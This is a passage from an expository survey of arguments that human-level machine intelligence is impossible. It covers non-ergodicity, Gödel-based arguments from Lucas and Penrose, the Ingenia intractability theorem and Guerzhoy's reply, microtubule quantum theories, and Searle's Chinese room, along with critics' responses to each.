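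Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. A learning system adjusts itself to reduce its average error on a set of training examples. That average reliably predicts later errors only if the later cases come from the same probability distribution as the examples. They argue that human life never meets this condition. People and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so no sample of past behaviour is representative, and a deployed system will always face situations that differ from its training data. Their 2021 paper gives the example of a self-driving car in downtown San Francisco that might meet a low-flying flock of birds just as a child runs into the road after a ball.

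The step from "non-ergodic" to "unlearnable" is the weakest in the argument, and it fails even for the gamble. A player who writes down the multiplier in every round will find 1.5 and 0.6 about equally often. From that one record she can work out the rules of the game and the likely outcome for every other player, because the multiplier is ergodic even though her wealth is not. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble is too simple to represent real complex systems. That is fair, but then something besides non-ergodicity must make those systems unlearnable.

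Non-ergodicity also does not imply that training data and later cases differ. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin and tosses it repeatedly. The process is non-ergodic because the share of heads settles at either 90% or 10%, while the average over all draws is 50%. But the bag never changes, so new sequences come from the same source as old ones, and a learner who has seen many can adapt quickly to a new one. After one head, the chance that the coin favours heads is 90%, and after three in a row it is 99.9%.

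Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that any system trained well enough to predict the next item in sequences like these must adapt in this way. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots, on artificial sequences whose statistics they knew exactly, including non-ergodic ones. During training, the networks' errors approached the curves the theory predicted, in which error falls as a network sees more of a sequence.

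Mathematicians have also studied learning under much weaker assumptions than Landgrebe and Smith allow for. In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, Hanneke (2017) considered data that need not be independent or ergodic, or even have stable statistics. He proved that if a learner can keep adjusting to new cases, there are learning rules that succeed on every source of data where success is possible. *Universally Consistent Online Learning with Arbitrarily Dependent Responses* (2022) presents a rule that works whenever the statistics of the inputs stay the same over time, even if the inputs are not ergodic.

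These results do not fully answer Landgrebe and Smith's argument. Hanneke's guarantees concern average error in the long run, which could be longer than anyone has. Riechers and colleagues deal only with sequences from the same mixture of sources as the training data, so their results would not cover a third kind of coin. The serious difficulty is therefore that new kinds of situation keep arising, and nothing in past data guarantees that a learner will handle them. But a learner can succeed without a guarantee, and people don't have one either.

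### Their answer to the argument from physics

Landgrebe and Smith also object to the argument from Deutsch's principle, first because the principle is a conjecture, as Deutsch himself held. This shows that the argument is not a proof, but it gives no reason to think the conclusion is false.

Critics have a stronger case when they say that the argument takes the equations and the starting state for granted. A quantum description of a brain would have to cover roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles, plus the surroundings that the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with. Nobody can measure all that, but a simulation could use a coarser description. Researchers who map brains work with neurons and synapses, and whether that level of detail would be enough is an empirical question.

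Finally, Landgrebe and Smith argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open world, because it would reproduce only a single trajectory of a non-ergodic system. This is true, but the original brain had not solved the problem of forecasting an open world either. An exact copy of a good doctor would treat patients as well as the doctor does, even though it would be no better at forecasting next year's epidemics.

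Landgrebe and Smith argue that the relevant models cannot be obtained in practice, and they grant that this view is compatible with simulation being possible in principle. Yet they also say that human-level machine intelligence is mathematically impossible and that no machine will ever achieve it. Given their concession, their thesis is a claim about what people can find out and build. It could still be true, but supporting it requires evidence about methods, including methods that nobody has tried yet.

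### Turing's unpredictable program

It can be extremely hard to infer a mechanism from its behaviour, even when the mechanism is small. Turing described a program he set up on the Manchester computer using only 1,000 units of storage. When given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the output for an untried number. There are about 10<sup>16</sup> such numbers, so at two seconds each, collecting every output would take more than 600 million years. Turing suggested a thousand years as a reasonable time for the task, in which an observer would see about one output in 600,000.

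Since a brain is far more complicated than that program, the example supports Landgrebe and Smith's view that nobody will be able to model a person just by watching their behaviour. But Turing used it against an argument that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. He replied that behaviour can follow laws even when people fail to find them. The Manchester program ran on a machine, although no observer could have found the rule behind its replies. His observer also saw only those replies, whereas neuroscientists can look inside the brain.

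### Simon's two arguments

The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, reconstructs the book's case as two separate arguments. Both use the book's idea of an "adequate and synoptic" model. A model is synoptic if engineers could use it to build or imitate the system it models. It is adequate if it meets the task's requirements, so it may be approximate as long as its errors do not matter for the task.

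Simon calls one of them the coping argument:

- Some complex systems have no adequate and synoptic model that a computer could run.
- People cope with the complex systems around them.
- If brains were computers, people could cope only by running adequate and synoptic models of some of those systems.
- Therefore brains are not computers.

The emulation argument starts from the same claim about complex systems, with the added premise that the brain is one of them. The argument is that without an adequate model, nobody could emulate a brain closely enough, and so brains are not computers. Simon uses "brains are computers" to mean that computation explains human-level intelligence. For the sake of argument, he grants that some complex systems have no adequate and synoptic model.

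Simon responds to the coping argument by asking how well people cope. If coping means doing as well as someone with adequate models would, people do not cope. Nobody knows whether it will rain on a particular street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so people pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the market. If coping means getting by with rules of thumb, people do cope, but a computer can also follow rules of thumb, such as advising someone to pack an umbrella, without an adequate model of the atmosphere. Simon adds that something can be complex and chaotic, as a hurricane is, without doing well.

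Landgrebe and Smith have replied that they never made the coping argument and agree that it is flawed. Yet their 2026 paper defines intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". If computers lack this ability, Landgrebe and Smith need to explain what brains do that no computer could. They say instead that nobody understands how even a parrot masters a new situation, which may be true but isn't evidence that a computer couldn't do the same.

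In reply to the emulation argument, Simon distinguishes copying a particular brain from building something of the same general kind. Forecasters cannot predict days ahead which houses a hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a storm that behaves like a hurricane. Similarly, a model of Simon could be as intelligent as Simon without making every choice he would make. He compares this to the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that hip-hop producers used to make music even though it could not capture the fine timing of a human drummer.

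Simon claims that Landgrebe and Smith have not shown that intelligence depends on details no one can model. It might, so the distinction doesn't prove that a simulated brain would be intelligent, and Simon does not say that it does.

### Rapaport's two meanings of "cannot"

Landgrebe and Smith say that mathematicians cannot model complex systems, which could mean that no known method works or that no method could ever work. Rapaport argues that they assert the second but support only the first. Turing proved an impossibility of the second kind by showing that assuming a general method for deciding whether a program stops leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith cite his proof as an example of the kind of impossibility they mean, but Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book, only a survey of present methods and their shortcomings, with repeated remarks that no "existing" or "known"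 mathematics will do.

Landgrebe and Smith say that success would take mathematical discoveries more far-reaching than the calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled such discoveries out. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined the calculus either. Landgrebe and Smith also compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine. But a perpetual motion machine would break well-tested laws of physics, whereas no known law forbids intelligent matter, and every human brain is an example of it.

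Rapaport also argues that a machine would not need a perfect model. People crash cars, miss puns and respond badly in emergencies. Human abilities vary, and a machine only has to fall within their range. He suggests that leaving things out may even be necessary, because a mind that tried to take account of everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

Landgrebe and Smith deny that they ever asked for perfection, and say that nobody has any idea how to emulate human intelligence at any level of exactness. But in *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they allow that computers can produce partial emulations of the mind, much as a forecast partially emulates the weather. To rule out human-level machines, they would have to show that no partial emulation could ever be good enough. By their own definition, whether an emulation is good enough depends on how much error the task allows. Small errors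 ruin a month-long weather forecast, but a conversation can go well in many different ways.

### Whether the argument proves too much

Brains, too, work from limited past experience. Natural selection shaped human genes in environments without writing, cars or calculus. A child grows up in one place and time, among a small part of humanity. By Landgrebe and Smith's reasoning, neither background represents what the adult will face, yet adults learn to drive and some learn calculus. So a mismatch between past and future is not enough to rule out intelligence. Something about brains lets them handle new situations despite limited experience, and Landgrebe and Smith would need to explain why a computer could not have it too.

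One reason Landgrebe and Smith give in the book is that a program can adequately model only logic systems, because it becomes a process of the computer that runs it, and the computer is a logic system. Simon replies that this confuses what a model is made of with what it represents. He mentions the Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, but the only way to find out what the patterns will do is to run the program. Landgrebe and Smith answer that such output merely resembles that of a complex system. But human-level intelligence is a matter of what a system can do, so a close enough resemblance would be sufficient.

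Landgrebe and Smith also applied the argument to much simpler abilities, claiming in 2021 that engineers cannot build even the intelligence of an insect. They used the roboticist Rodney Brooks's standard, which requires an agent to move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce. Their main example of a machine that nobody could train adequately for its surroundings was the self-driving car in San Francisco. In June 2024 Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to everyone in that city. The cars do not have a human driver's full range, since they keep to areas that Waymo has mapped and remote staff can advise them. They also do not meet Brooks's requirement to reproduce. But they cope with the city's streets, even though no training set could have contained every combination of birds, children and fog.

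### Machines that are not models of a brain

The book assumes that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system". Rapaport compares this to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. A reviewer of the book in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) adds that the brain does more than produce intelligence, so it is unclear how much of it anyone would need to emulate.

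Turing had already described a way to build an intelligent machine without a model of the adult mind. He suggested writing a program for a simple "child machine" and then educating it. Experimenters would try one machine, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the machine, even though it would follow an exact algorithm at every step.

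Landgrebe and Smith reject a related argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, who reasoned that if evolution produced intelligence, people can produce it too. They answer that evolution is even more complex than the intelligent life it produced, and that nobody knows how to emulate it or engineer an animal's drive to survive. But Turing's method requires only different versions of a learning program and a way to tell which learn better, not an emulation of evolution.

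The difficulty of modelling brains is irrelevant to a machine of this kind, so Landgrebe and Smith's case against it depends on their claim about training data. They distrust most existing benchmarks, but they expect that if testers keep renewing their tests with material held back from training, machines will fail on sequences of words and symbols that were not in their training data. A correct proof of a previously unproved theorem would be such a sequence, so researchers can test this prediction without modelling a brain.

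## Theorems said to rule out human-level machines

Landgrebe and Smith offered no proof for their claim that human-level machine intelligence is mathematically impossible, but other critics have offered proofs. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used a theorem of Kurt Gödel to argue that human mathematicians can do something no computer can, which would make premise 4 false. More recently, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues granted that a suitable program may exist, but argued that nobody could produce it by training a machine on human data, because the training would take an astronomical amount of time.

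### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of starting statements, called axioms, and exact rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Because the rules are exact, a computer can check any proof in the system, and could list all its theorems if it ran forever. In 1931 Gödel proved that every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic fails to prove some true statement about whole numbers.

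Gödel gave each statement and each proof a code number, which turns claims about proofs into claims about numbers. For any such system F, he could then construct a statement G that is true exactly when F has no proof of G. If F proved G, it could also prove that G has a proof, because F includes enough arithmetic to verify one. That would contradict G and make F inconsistent. A consistent F therefore has no proof of G, so G is true.

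This reasoning can be written as a proof in F, so F can prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which a consistent F cannot do. Therefore no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

### Lucas's argument and Penrose's first version

Lucas published *Minds, Machines and Gödel* in 1961. His argument has four steps:

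1. A machine that produces mathematical truths by fixed rules corresponds to a formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a Gödel statement that it cannot prove.
3. A person who understands Gödel's proof can see that this statement is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine cannot, whichever machine it is.

If an engineer tried to repair the machine by adding the missing statement to its axioms, the enlarged system would have a Gödel statement of its own, and Lucas would find that one too.

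Penrose recast the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), using computations that never stop. Some of these are easy to recognise. A program that searches for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers will run for ever, and anyone can see why. Penrose supposed that an algorithm A captures every method mathematicians have for recognising such cases. Given a program and an input, A stops only when it has established that the program will never stop on that input. He then reasoned as follows:

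1. Number all the programs that take a single number as input, and ask A about program *n* running on input *n*.
2. This question depends only on *n*, so A used in this way is one of the programs on the list. Call it program *k*.
3. Ask A about program *k* running on input *k*. That is the very computation A is now carrying out.
4. If A stopped, it would have established that this computation never stops, and it would be wrong.
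5. So if A is sound, meaning that it is never wrong, the computation runs for ever and A never reports the fact.

Anyone who follows these steps and knows that A is sound also knows that the computation runs for ever, although A cannot establish this. Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not find truths using any algorithm they could know to be sound.

### Whether people know that they are consistent

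Both arguments depend on people knowing that the machine is consistent or sound. The philosopher Hilary Putnam explained why this is a problem in 1960, a year before Lucas's paper appeared. A person can prove only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To go further than F, the person must know that F is consistent.

Mathematicians have good reasons to think that a textbook system of arithmetic never contradicts itself. But the system Lucas needs would have to prove everything a mathematician could ever prove, and might be as complicated as a brain. Nobody could read through such a system and tell that it would never contradict itself. Experts have misjudged far shorter systems. Gottlob Frege spent years on a set of axioms for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction that followed from them.

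Lucas replied that people contradict themselves only by mistake, and withdraw a claim when they notice the conflict. An inconsistent formal system can prove anything, including 2 + 2 = 5. But a computer does not have to treat every conclusion it prints as a permanent theorem. It can follow its program perfectly while the program makes guesses, checks them against each other and withdraws some of them.

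Turing had answered the mathematical objection in his 1950 paper. He accepted that any particular machine has limits, but pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect free of them. He added that people feel superior when a machine wrongly answers a question beyond its limits, though they often give wrong answers themselves. Beating one machine on such a question also doesn't show that a person can beat every machine, because another machine may be able to answer it. In a 1947 lecture, he had already observed that the theorems rule out a machine that is both infallible and intelligent, but don't limit how intelligent a machine can be if it can make mistakes.

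The philosopher C. H. Whiteley parodied the argument in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction. Nobody would infer that other people have a mental power Lucas lacks, because the sentence refers specifically to him, as a Gödel statement refers to a particular system.

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. He hoped the first was true but did not claim that his theorem proved it.

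### Penrose's second version

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument meant to work without inspecting a particular algorithm and judging it sound. A mathematician supposes that all her methods together are equivalent to some formal system F. She is sure that her methods are sound, so F would be sound too. Adding the statement "I am F" to F would then give a larger sound system, F′, whose Gödel statement must be true. She worked this out by supposing that she is F, and F′ can prove anything she can work out from that supposition. But F′ cannot prove its own Gödel statement. Penrose took the contradiction to show that she is not F, whatever F may be.

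David Chalmers considered this Penrose's strongest argument, and in a 1995 review he traced its flaw to the mathematician's certainty that her own methods are sound. That certainty leads to a contradiction even without the assumption that she is a machine. A simplified version uses the sentence "I will never be certain of this sentence". If she became certain of it, it would be false. Since she is sure that all her certainties are true, she concludes that she will never be certain of the sentence. But that conclusion is the sentence itself, so she is now certain of it, which is a contradiction.

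Penrose's contradiction arises for any reasoner with these powers, whether she thinks with neurons, transistors or an immaterial soul. Her excessive confidence in herself therefore explains the contradiction better than the claim that she is not a computer. A person can have strong grounds for trusting her own reasoning without the absolute certainty that the argument requires.

The logician Solomon Feferman, also writing in 1995, listed technical errors in Penrose's treatment of Gödel's theorems. He objected to the picture of mathematicians as deriving theorems from fixed axioms, since working mathematicians rely heavily on analogy, trial and error, and hunches. Feferman found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but said Penrose's argument did not strengthen that opinion.

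Even if an argument of this kind had succeeded, it would have shown only a narrow gap. The statement a machine could not prove would be an enormous formula about its own program, and a machine can plan a harvest or, as AI systems now do, prove new theorems without proving that formula.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

A recent theorem makes the assumption of soundness explicit. The computer scientists Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, proved that no AI system can have all three of the following properties:

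- It is accurate, meaning that it never gives a wrong answer, though it may reply "don't know".
- Some group of people trust it, meaning that they assume it is accurate.
- It is human-level, meaning that it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

The simplest form of the proof concerns a system A that judges whether programs stop. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a short program that runs A on the program's own code. If A answers that the program stops, the program loops forever. If A gives any other answer, the program stops at once. Either definite answer would therefore be wrong, so an accurate A must answer "don't know", and the program then stops. People who assume that A is accurate can follow this reasoning and conclude that the program stops, so they have solved a problem that A cannot. This form assumes that A always answers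 and never behaves randomly, but the full proof needs neither assumption.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning and to determining whether one point in a network can be reached from another. They also prove a version with a time limit. For any number of steps *T*, they can construct a question that A cannot answer unless it runs for almost *T* steps, even though the answer has a proof of fixed length. A new system trained to handle the program that A cannot will still fail on a similar program.

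Letting A answer with probabilities is not enough either. In another version, A may report a probability that a program stops, as long as it is within 0.25 of the true probability. There is still a program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99, but for which A can never give an answer if A always finishes its own work.

Unlike Lucas and Penrose, Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people can outdo every machine. Their definition of "human-level" is much stricter than the ordinary one, because a single failure disqualifies a system. Suppose Anna is never wrong, Ben assumes so, and a program could predict her answers. Someone could then write another program that does the opposite of whatever Anna predicts it will do. She would have to abstain, Ben could work out what the program does, and Anna would not count as human-level. A second computer could also find the answer by running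 the short program until it stops.

A machine that is sometimes wrong, as every mathematician is, falls outside the theorem and could match people at all cognitive work. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that looser definitions could be useful and that an accurate, trusted system might still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The theorem limits the guarantees people can have about a very capable machine, much as Turing said in 1947, but it does not affect premise 4.

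### Quantum events in microtubules

Penrose believed his argument had shown that the brain does something non-computable, so he looked for a physical process that could be responsible. He proposed a new physical law because ordinary quantum mechanics could not explain non-computable behavior, since a Turing machine can compute whatever a quantum computer can.

In quantum theory a particle can be in a superposition, a state that combines two alternatives such as being here and being there. Penrose suggested that a superposition collapses into one alternative by itself after a time of about

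*t* = *ħ*/*E*

where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and *E* measures the gravitational difference between the alternatives. A larger difference gives a quicker collapse. He further suggested that the result of the collapse is neither random nor computable, and this is the part of the proposal on which his case against computers depends.

The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this might happen in microtubules, hollow protein tubes about 25 nanometres across that stiffen cells and carry cargo along neurons. In orchestrated objective reduction, the theory he and Penrose developed in the 1990s, the proteins in these tubes enter superpositions, and the collapses produce moments of consciousness and influence how neurons fire.

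Any collision with a surrounding molecule tends to destroy a superposition, a process called decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that in a brain, a neuron could stay in a superposition of firing and not firing for about 10<sup>−20</sup> seconds, and a microtubule could stay in a superposition for about 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds. Neurons take at least a thousandth of a second to act, which is ten billion times longer than the microtubule estimate.

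Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed the wrong model. He had assumed superpositions spread over nanometres along the tube, whereas the theory requires much smaller separations within each protein. They also objected that in his formula a superposition lasts longer in a warmer brain, contrary to what physicists expect. Their corrected estimate of how long a superposition lasts was 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> seconds. To reach the tens of milliseconds that the theory requires, they also had to assume that ordered water and a gel around the tubes shield them from disturbance. Tegmark's estimate therefore does not refute every version of the theory, but their reply depends on several conditions that nobody has shown to hold in living neurons.

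Experiments have since shown that microtubules can have some quantum properties at room temperature. In 2024 Nathan Babcock, Philip Kurian and colleagues reported signs of superradiance in them, an effect in which many molecules emit light collectively. But this emission ends within billionths of a second, and the experiment did not involve neurons processing information. Also in 2024, Sana Khan, Michael Wiest and colleagues gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules, and the rats took on average 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. Wiest regards such findings as support for a quantum theory of consciousness, and argued for one in a 2025 review. The rat experiment suggests that microtubules are involved in anaesthesia, but a drug that alters them could act through ordinary chemistry.

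Physicists have also looked for the collapse. Some versions of the gravitational theory imply that charged particles give off faint radiation, but a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy did not find the expected amount. In 2022 Maaneli Derakhshani and colleagues concluded that this made the simplest form of the Penrose–Hameroff theory highly implausible. Forms of the theory that don't predict the radiation remain possible.

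If someone found that microtubules keep superpositions for a full second, the brain might contain a quantum computer. The brain would then be harder to simulate on ordinary chips but still computable, so the argument against computers would still fail. Only evidence for the new law, under which the outcome of a collapse would be non-computable, would contradict premise 4, and none of these experiments tested for that. Even if the law were real, engineers might be able to build a machine that used it, though the machine would not be a computer in Turing's sense.

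### The Ingenia theorem

The other family of arguments is compatible with the view that the brain computes. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed to have proved that making a human-like system by machine learning is intractable.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she likes, and she can use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. Each example pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour *b*, both written as strings of binary digits, and the examples come from a probability distribution *D*. For each situation, only some of the possible behaviours *B* are ones a person might show, and these form the set *B*<sub>s</sub>. Dr Ingenia has to find an algorithm A, whose program is no longer than some limit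 *K*, such that

Pr[A(*s*) is in *B*<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |*B*<sub>s</sub>|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The fraction on the right is the success rate of blind guessing, and *n* is the length of the description of a situation. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Her method may also fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success, δ(*n*), stays above a similar limit. Suppose that one behaviour in four is appropriate, *n* is 1,000, and both limits are 1/*n*. Her method then needs to find an algorithm that is right 25.1% of the time, and to do so only once in a thousand attempts.

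Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. Their Ingenia theorem states that it is intractable even with such a low bar. More exactly, it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Almost all computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

The proof connects AI-by-Learning to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. In this problem, someone receives strings of *n* binary digits, each string labelled 0 or 1, and must determine which of two cases applies, given a promise that one of them does. Either a fast program of at most *k* digits gives the right label every time, or no program of that size is right more often than 1/2 + 1/2<sup>*n*<sup>1−δ</sup></sup>, where δ is now a constant between 0 and 1. If δ is one half and the strings are 10,000 digits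 long, the advantage over guessing in the second case is at most one part in 10<sup>30</sup>.

Suppose that Dr Ingenia did have a fast learning method. Someone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance in this way:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels 0 and 1 as behaviours, and set *K* equal to *k*.
2. Run the learning method many times, and test each resulting algorithm on fresh examples.
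3. Keep the best one. If it clearly does better than guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

For instance, if the best algorithm labels 5,600 of 10,000 fresh strings correctly, luck is a very unlikely explanation. In the second case, no program of that size could do so well. The procedure would therefore quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this contradiction that Dr Ingenia's method cannot exist. They infer that any AI system made in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human-like but will behave very differently from a human in rigorous tests.

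### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024) found a gap in this proof in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. Dr Ingenia's task is described with *D* as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof allows *D* to be any distribution that a fast process could generate. The labelled strings in Perfect-vs-Chance need not resemble anything people do, so a method that learned human behaviour well might learn nothing from them. The three-step procedure would then give wrong answers, and the proof would not reach its contradiction.

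The theorem establishes that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast process could produce. As Guerzhoy notes, computer scientists have long known that some easily computed functions are too hard to learn from examples. Cryptographers rely on functions that are easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse.

Human behaviour is far more orderly than that. A chess player's moves follow the rules of chess, and photographs of the world have edges, surfaces and objects. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because puzzles of that type are intractable in general. Deciding whether a logical formula can be true is intractable in general, as far as anyone knows, but it is easy if each clause contains at most two variables.

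He also shows that the proof would rule out things that computers already do. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, which neural networks learned to classify well in 2012. If *D* stood for ImageNet's pictures and labels instead of human situations and behaviours, every step of the proof would stay the same. The proof would even imply that learning whether an image is darker or lighter than a medium grey is intractable.

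Van Rooij and colleagues had argued that the real task is at least as hard as Dr Ingenia's, because she has perfect data and every other advantage. Guerzhoy answers that these advantages make her task easier, but that requiring her method to work on arbitrary data may make it harder.

One possible repair relies on the fact that people can follow algorithms, including hard ones such as encrypting a message, so some human behaviour may be as hard to learn as the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance. Guerzhoy doubts that this would help. People have small working memories, so they usually carry out long procedures on paper, and if the examples include the written steps, the procedure may be easy to learn. If the steps are hidden, the task may be unlearnable but uninteresting. Nobody can predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, and a machine does not need to do so to match human abilities.

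Van Rooij has stressed that the theorem covers only distributions that a fast process could generate. This restriction is real, but it does not close the gap, because the outputs of many encryption methods also satisfy it. She and Guest repeated the conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writing that the sun will die before machine learning produces a human-level system. The article's main text does not discuss Guerzhoy's objection.

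The performance of chatbots is another reason to doubt that the theorem applies to human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues hold that existing AI systems fail to meet even Dr Ingenia's low standard, but chatbots do far better than blind guessing. They give sensible replies to a great many questions, some of them thousands of words long, whereas a random string of letters is almost never a sensible reply. Chatbots may still fail on longer and more complicated situations, since intractability concerns how the required computation grows as *n* increases without limit. But people also fail when situations become complicated enough, and we can't tell from intractability alone how large *n* must be before the computation becomes impractical.

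Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable, and he does not claim to have shown that it is possible. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that only someone with a fast method guaranteed to succeed could call it inevitable. But people often find things without a guaranteed method. For example, mathematicians prove theorems every day, although no known fast method finds a proof whenever a reasonably short one exists.

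### What a valid proof would have to show

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts doubts about language models by the kind of limit they invoke, including uncomputability, intractability and unlearnability. Each kind of limit would require a different proof, but any proof would have to start by exactly defining an ability that people actually have. Infallibly knowing one's own consistency is not such an ability, and neither is solving every problem that anyone could solve.

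To show that the ability is uncomputable, a critic would also have to identify something in the brain that no computer can reproduce, since an accurate simulation of the brain would have the same mathematical insights. Penrose understood this, so he extended his argument from logic to physics.

A proof of intractability would not have to involve physics, but it would require a mathematical description of human behaviour that captured its regularities, and it would have to show that these regularities do not make the learning problem easy. Every learning method has inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to find some patterns more readily than others. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet were designed to detect the same local features all over a picture, which suits photographs. The proof would have to cover methods whose biases suit human behaviour equally well,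 and show that these methods would already need a prohibitive amount of computation for situations of the size that people deal with.

A theorem ruling out human-level machines would also have to cover more than learning from behaviour. Dr Ingenia may use any method, but her only evidence is a collection of situations and responses. A real engineer can also study how neurons work, let a machine experiment on its surroundings, or test its answers against the world.

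Finally, the proof must not apply to children, since van Rooij and colleagues allow that human brains may be a kind of computer. Evolution gives children a head start in learning, so a critic would have to prove that engineers could never give machines a comparable one.

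## Thought experiments about understanding, skill and the body

Some philosophers object to machine intelligence without relying on a theorem. They may ask people to imagine a machine and notice what it lacks, or describe what skilled activity is like and argue that no program could work that way. These objections count against human-level machine intelligence only if what the machine lacks is an ability.

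### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People infer that he did not eat it. Schank's programs drew similar conclusions from stored information about what normally happens in restaurants. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, attacked the view that a computer running such a program literally understands the story. He imagined the following case:

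1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing.
2. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch by their shapes.
3. He receives a third batch, with more English rules that determine which Chinese symbols he should send out in response.
4. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules a program and the symbols he sends out answers, but he knows none of this.
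5. He gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

Searle is now doing everything the computer does, yet he doesn't understand the stories. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a person could follow the same program and understand nothing. His handling of the Chinese symbols lacks intentionality, the feature of beliefs and other mental states that makes them about something. He knows that the English word "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, but with Chinese he knows only which shapes go with which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies the argument's target as functionalism, the theory that causes and effects define a mental state, whatever material it occurs in.

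AI researchers who heard the example disagreed about what was wrong with it. According to the systems reply, the man is only part of a larger system that includes the rules and the scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

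That answer assumes that nothing inside a person can understand what the person does not. This is doubtful, because one system can contain another with different abilities. A laptop can run an imitation of an old games console, which can load games that the laptop's own operating system cannot read. In the same way, the memorised rules might support a second mind that does understand Chinese. Searle finds this absurd and says it would also mean that his stomach understands things, since an observer could describe digestion as information processing. But no description of his digestion would produce sensible answers to new questions about hamburgers.

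The scale of the task is also hard to picture. A small modern language model, with 10 billion adjustable numbers, does about 20 billion arithmetic operations to produce each word or fragment of a word. A man doing one operation a second would need more than 600 years to produce just one. Anyone who feels sure that nothing in such a process could understand Chinese is judging a process unlike any they have experienced.

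In the robot reply, the computer sits inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have causal links to the things they stand for. Searle answers by imagining himself in the computer's place. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. He adds that people who make this reply concede part of his case, since they make understanding depend on more than a program.

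The brain-simulator reply comes closest to the argument from brains. In it, a program copies the firing at every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain while she reads the stories. Searle imagines a man doing the same with water pipes. Each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse, and the man turns valves until the right answer comes out. Searle says neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to produce mental states.

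### What Searle grants

The water pipes nevertheless give the right answers. Searle accepts that a machine could answer the same questions as well as a native Chinese speaker without understanding any Chinese. He notes that his desk adding machine can calculate without understanding anything. He also agrees that people would find it irresistible to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved like a person and they knew nothing more about it. He considers brains to be machines and says that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could think too.

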